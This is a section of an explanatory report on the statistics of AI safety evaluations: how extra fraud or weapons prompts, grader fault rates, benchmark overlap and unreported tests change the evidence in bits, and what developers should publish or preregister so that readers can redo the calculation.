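### What more testing would change

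More fraud prompts would barely change the figures that allow for a fault. With a 5% chance of a fault, the ceiling is 4.32 bits, and the 720 prompts already provide 4.30. The table shows the effect of other changes, assuming that all the new outputs are harmless.

| Change | Fraud | Weapons | "Safe on both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 bits | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 more fraud prompts | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
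| 2,000 more weapons prompts | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Chance of a fault reduced to 1% | 6.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 more weapons prompts and a 1% chance of a fault | 6.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

More weapons prompts would help even if one of them produced a harmful output. At the limit of 0.1%, 3,000 prompts would produce three harmful outputs on average. Getting only one would therefore raise the weapons figure from 1.4 to 2.3 bits, before any allowance for a fault.

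To reduce the chance of a fault, the developer could slip known harmful outputs into the grader's queue to see whether it flags them, or ask experts to regrade a sample. Such checks would improve the fraud figure more than any number of new fraud prompts could. To strengthen the claim about both harms, the developer should start by adding more weapons prompts.

### What readers need to redo the calculation

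The table lists what a developer should publish, with an example of how each item could change the figures. The examples leave out the shared fault, so they start from 10.4 bits for fraud and 1.4 bits for weapons.

| What to publish | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis and its limit | The 1,000 weapons prompts give 1.4 bits against a rate of 0.1% or more, but 14.5 against 1% or more. |
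| The numbers of prompts and harmful outputs | One harmful output among the 720 fraud prompts would reduce 10.4 bits to 7.4. |
| The unit of analysis | If the 720 fraud outputs were five identical responses to each of 144 prompts, they would give 2.1 bits. |
| Overlap between benchmarks | A reader who didn't know about the 100 repeated prompts would calculate 11.9 bits for fraud. |
| The grader's error rates | If the grader misses one harmful output in five, the fraud figure is 8.3 bits. |
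| Evaluations run but not reported | If an unreported test had three harmful outputs from 300 new fraud prompts, the pooled figure would be 6.8 bits. |

Kaur proposes a longer template with 22 fields, to be completed once for each harm and model. It includes the unit of analysis, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation within clusters. It also includes an exact confidence interval, calculated from the actual counts because the exact method needs whole numbers and an effective sample size is usually a fraction. But it has no field for prompts that two benchmarks share or for the grader's error rates.

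Kaur argues that completing the template mostly means reporting data that laboratories already have. This is plausible for the counts but less so for two other fields, which cover how often the test would elicit harm from dangerous models and from acceptable ones.

Readers can't detect unreported evaluations from the published results. Kaur recommends that developers preregister the harms they will test, their sampling plans and their decision criteria. If they also register the list of benchmarks, readers can check that the final results include every one.

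Results also need a version and a date. Anthropic reported in October that Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5% of the malicious coding requests, compared with 90.3% in the September card. According to the card, scores for earlier models can differ between cards because of updates to the evaluations. Combining results from the two documents could therefore mix two versions of a test.

Srivastava suggests giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the results it affects. In the invented example, if the developer found that the grader for benchmarks A and B was faulty, the fraud result would no longer count, but the weapons result would still count as long as it came from a different grader.
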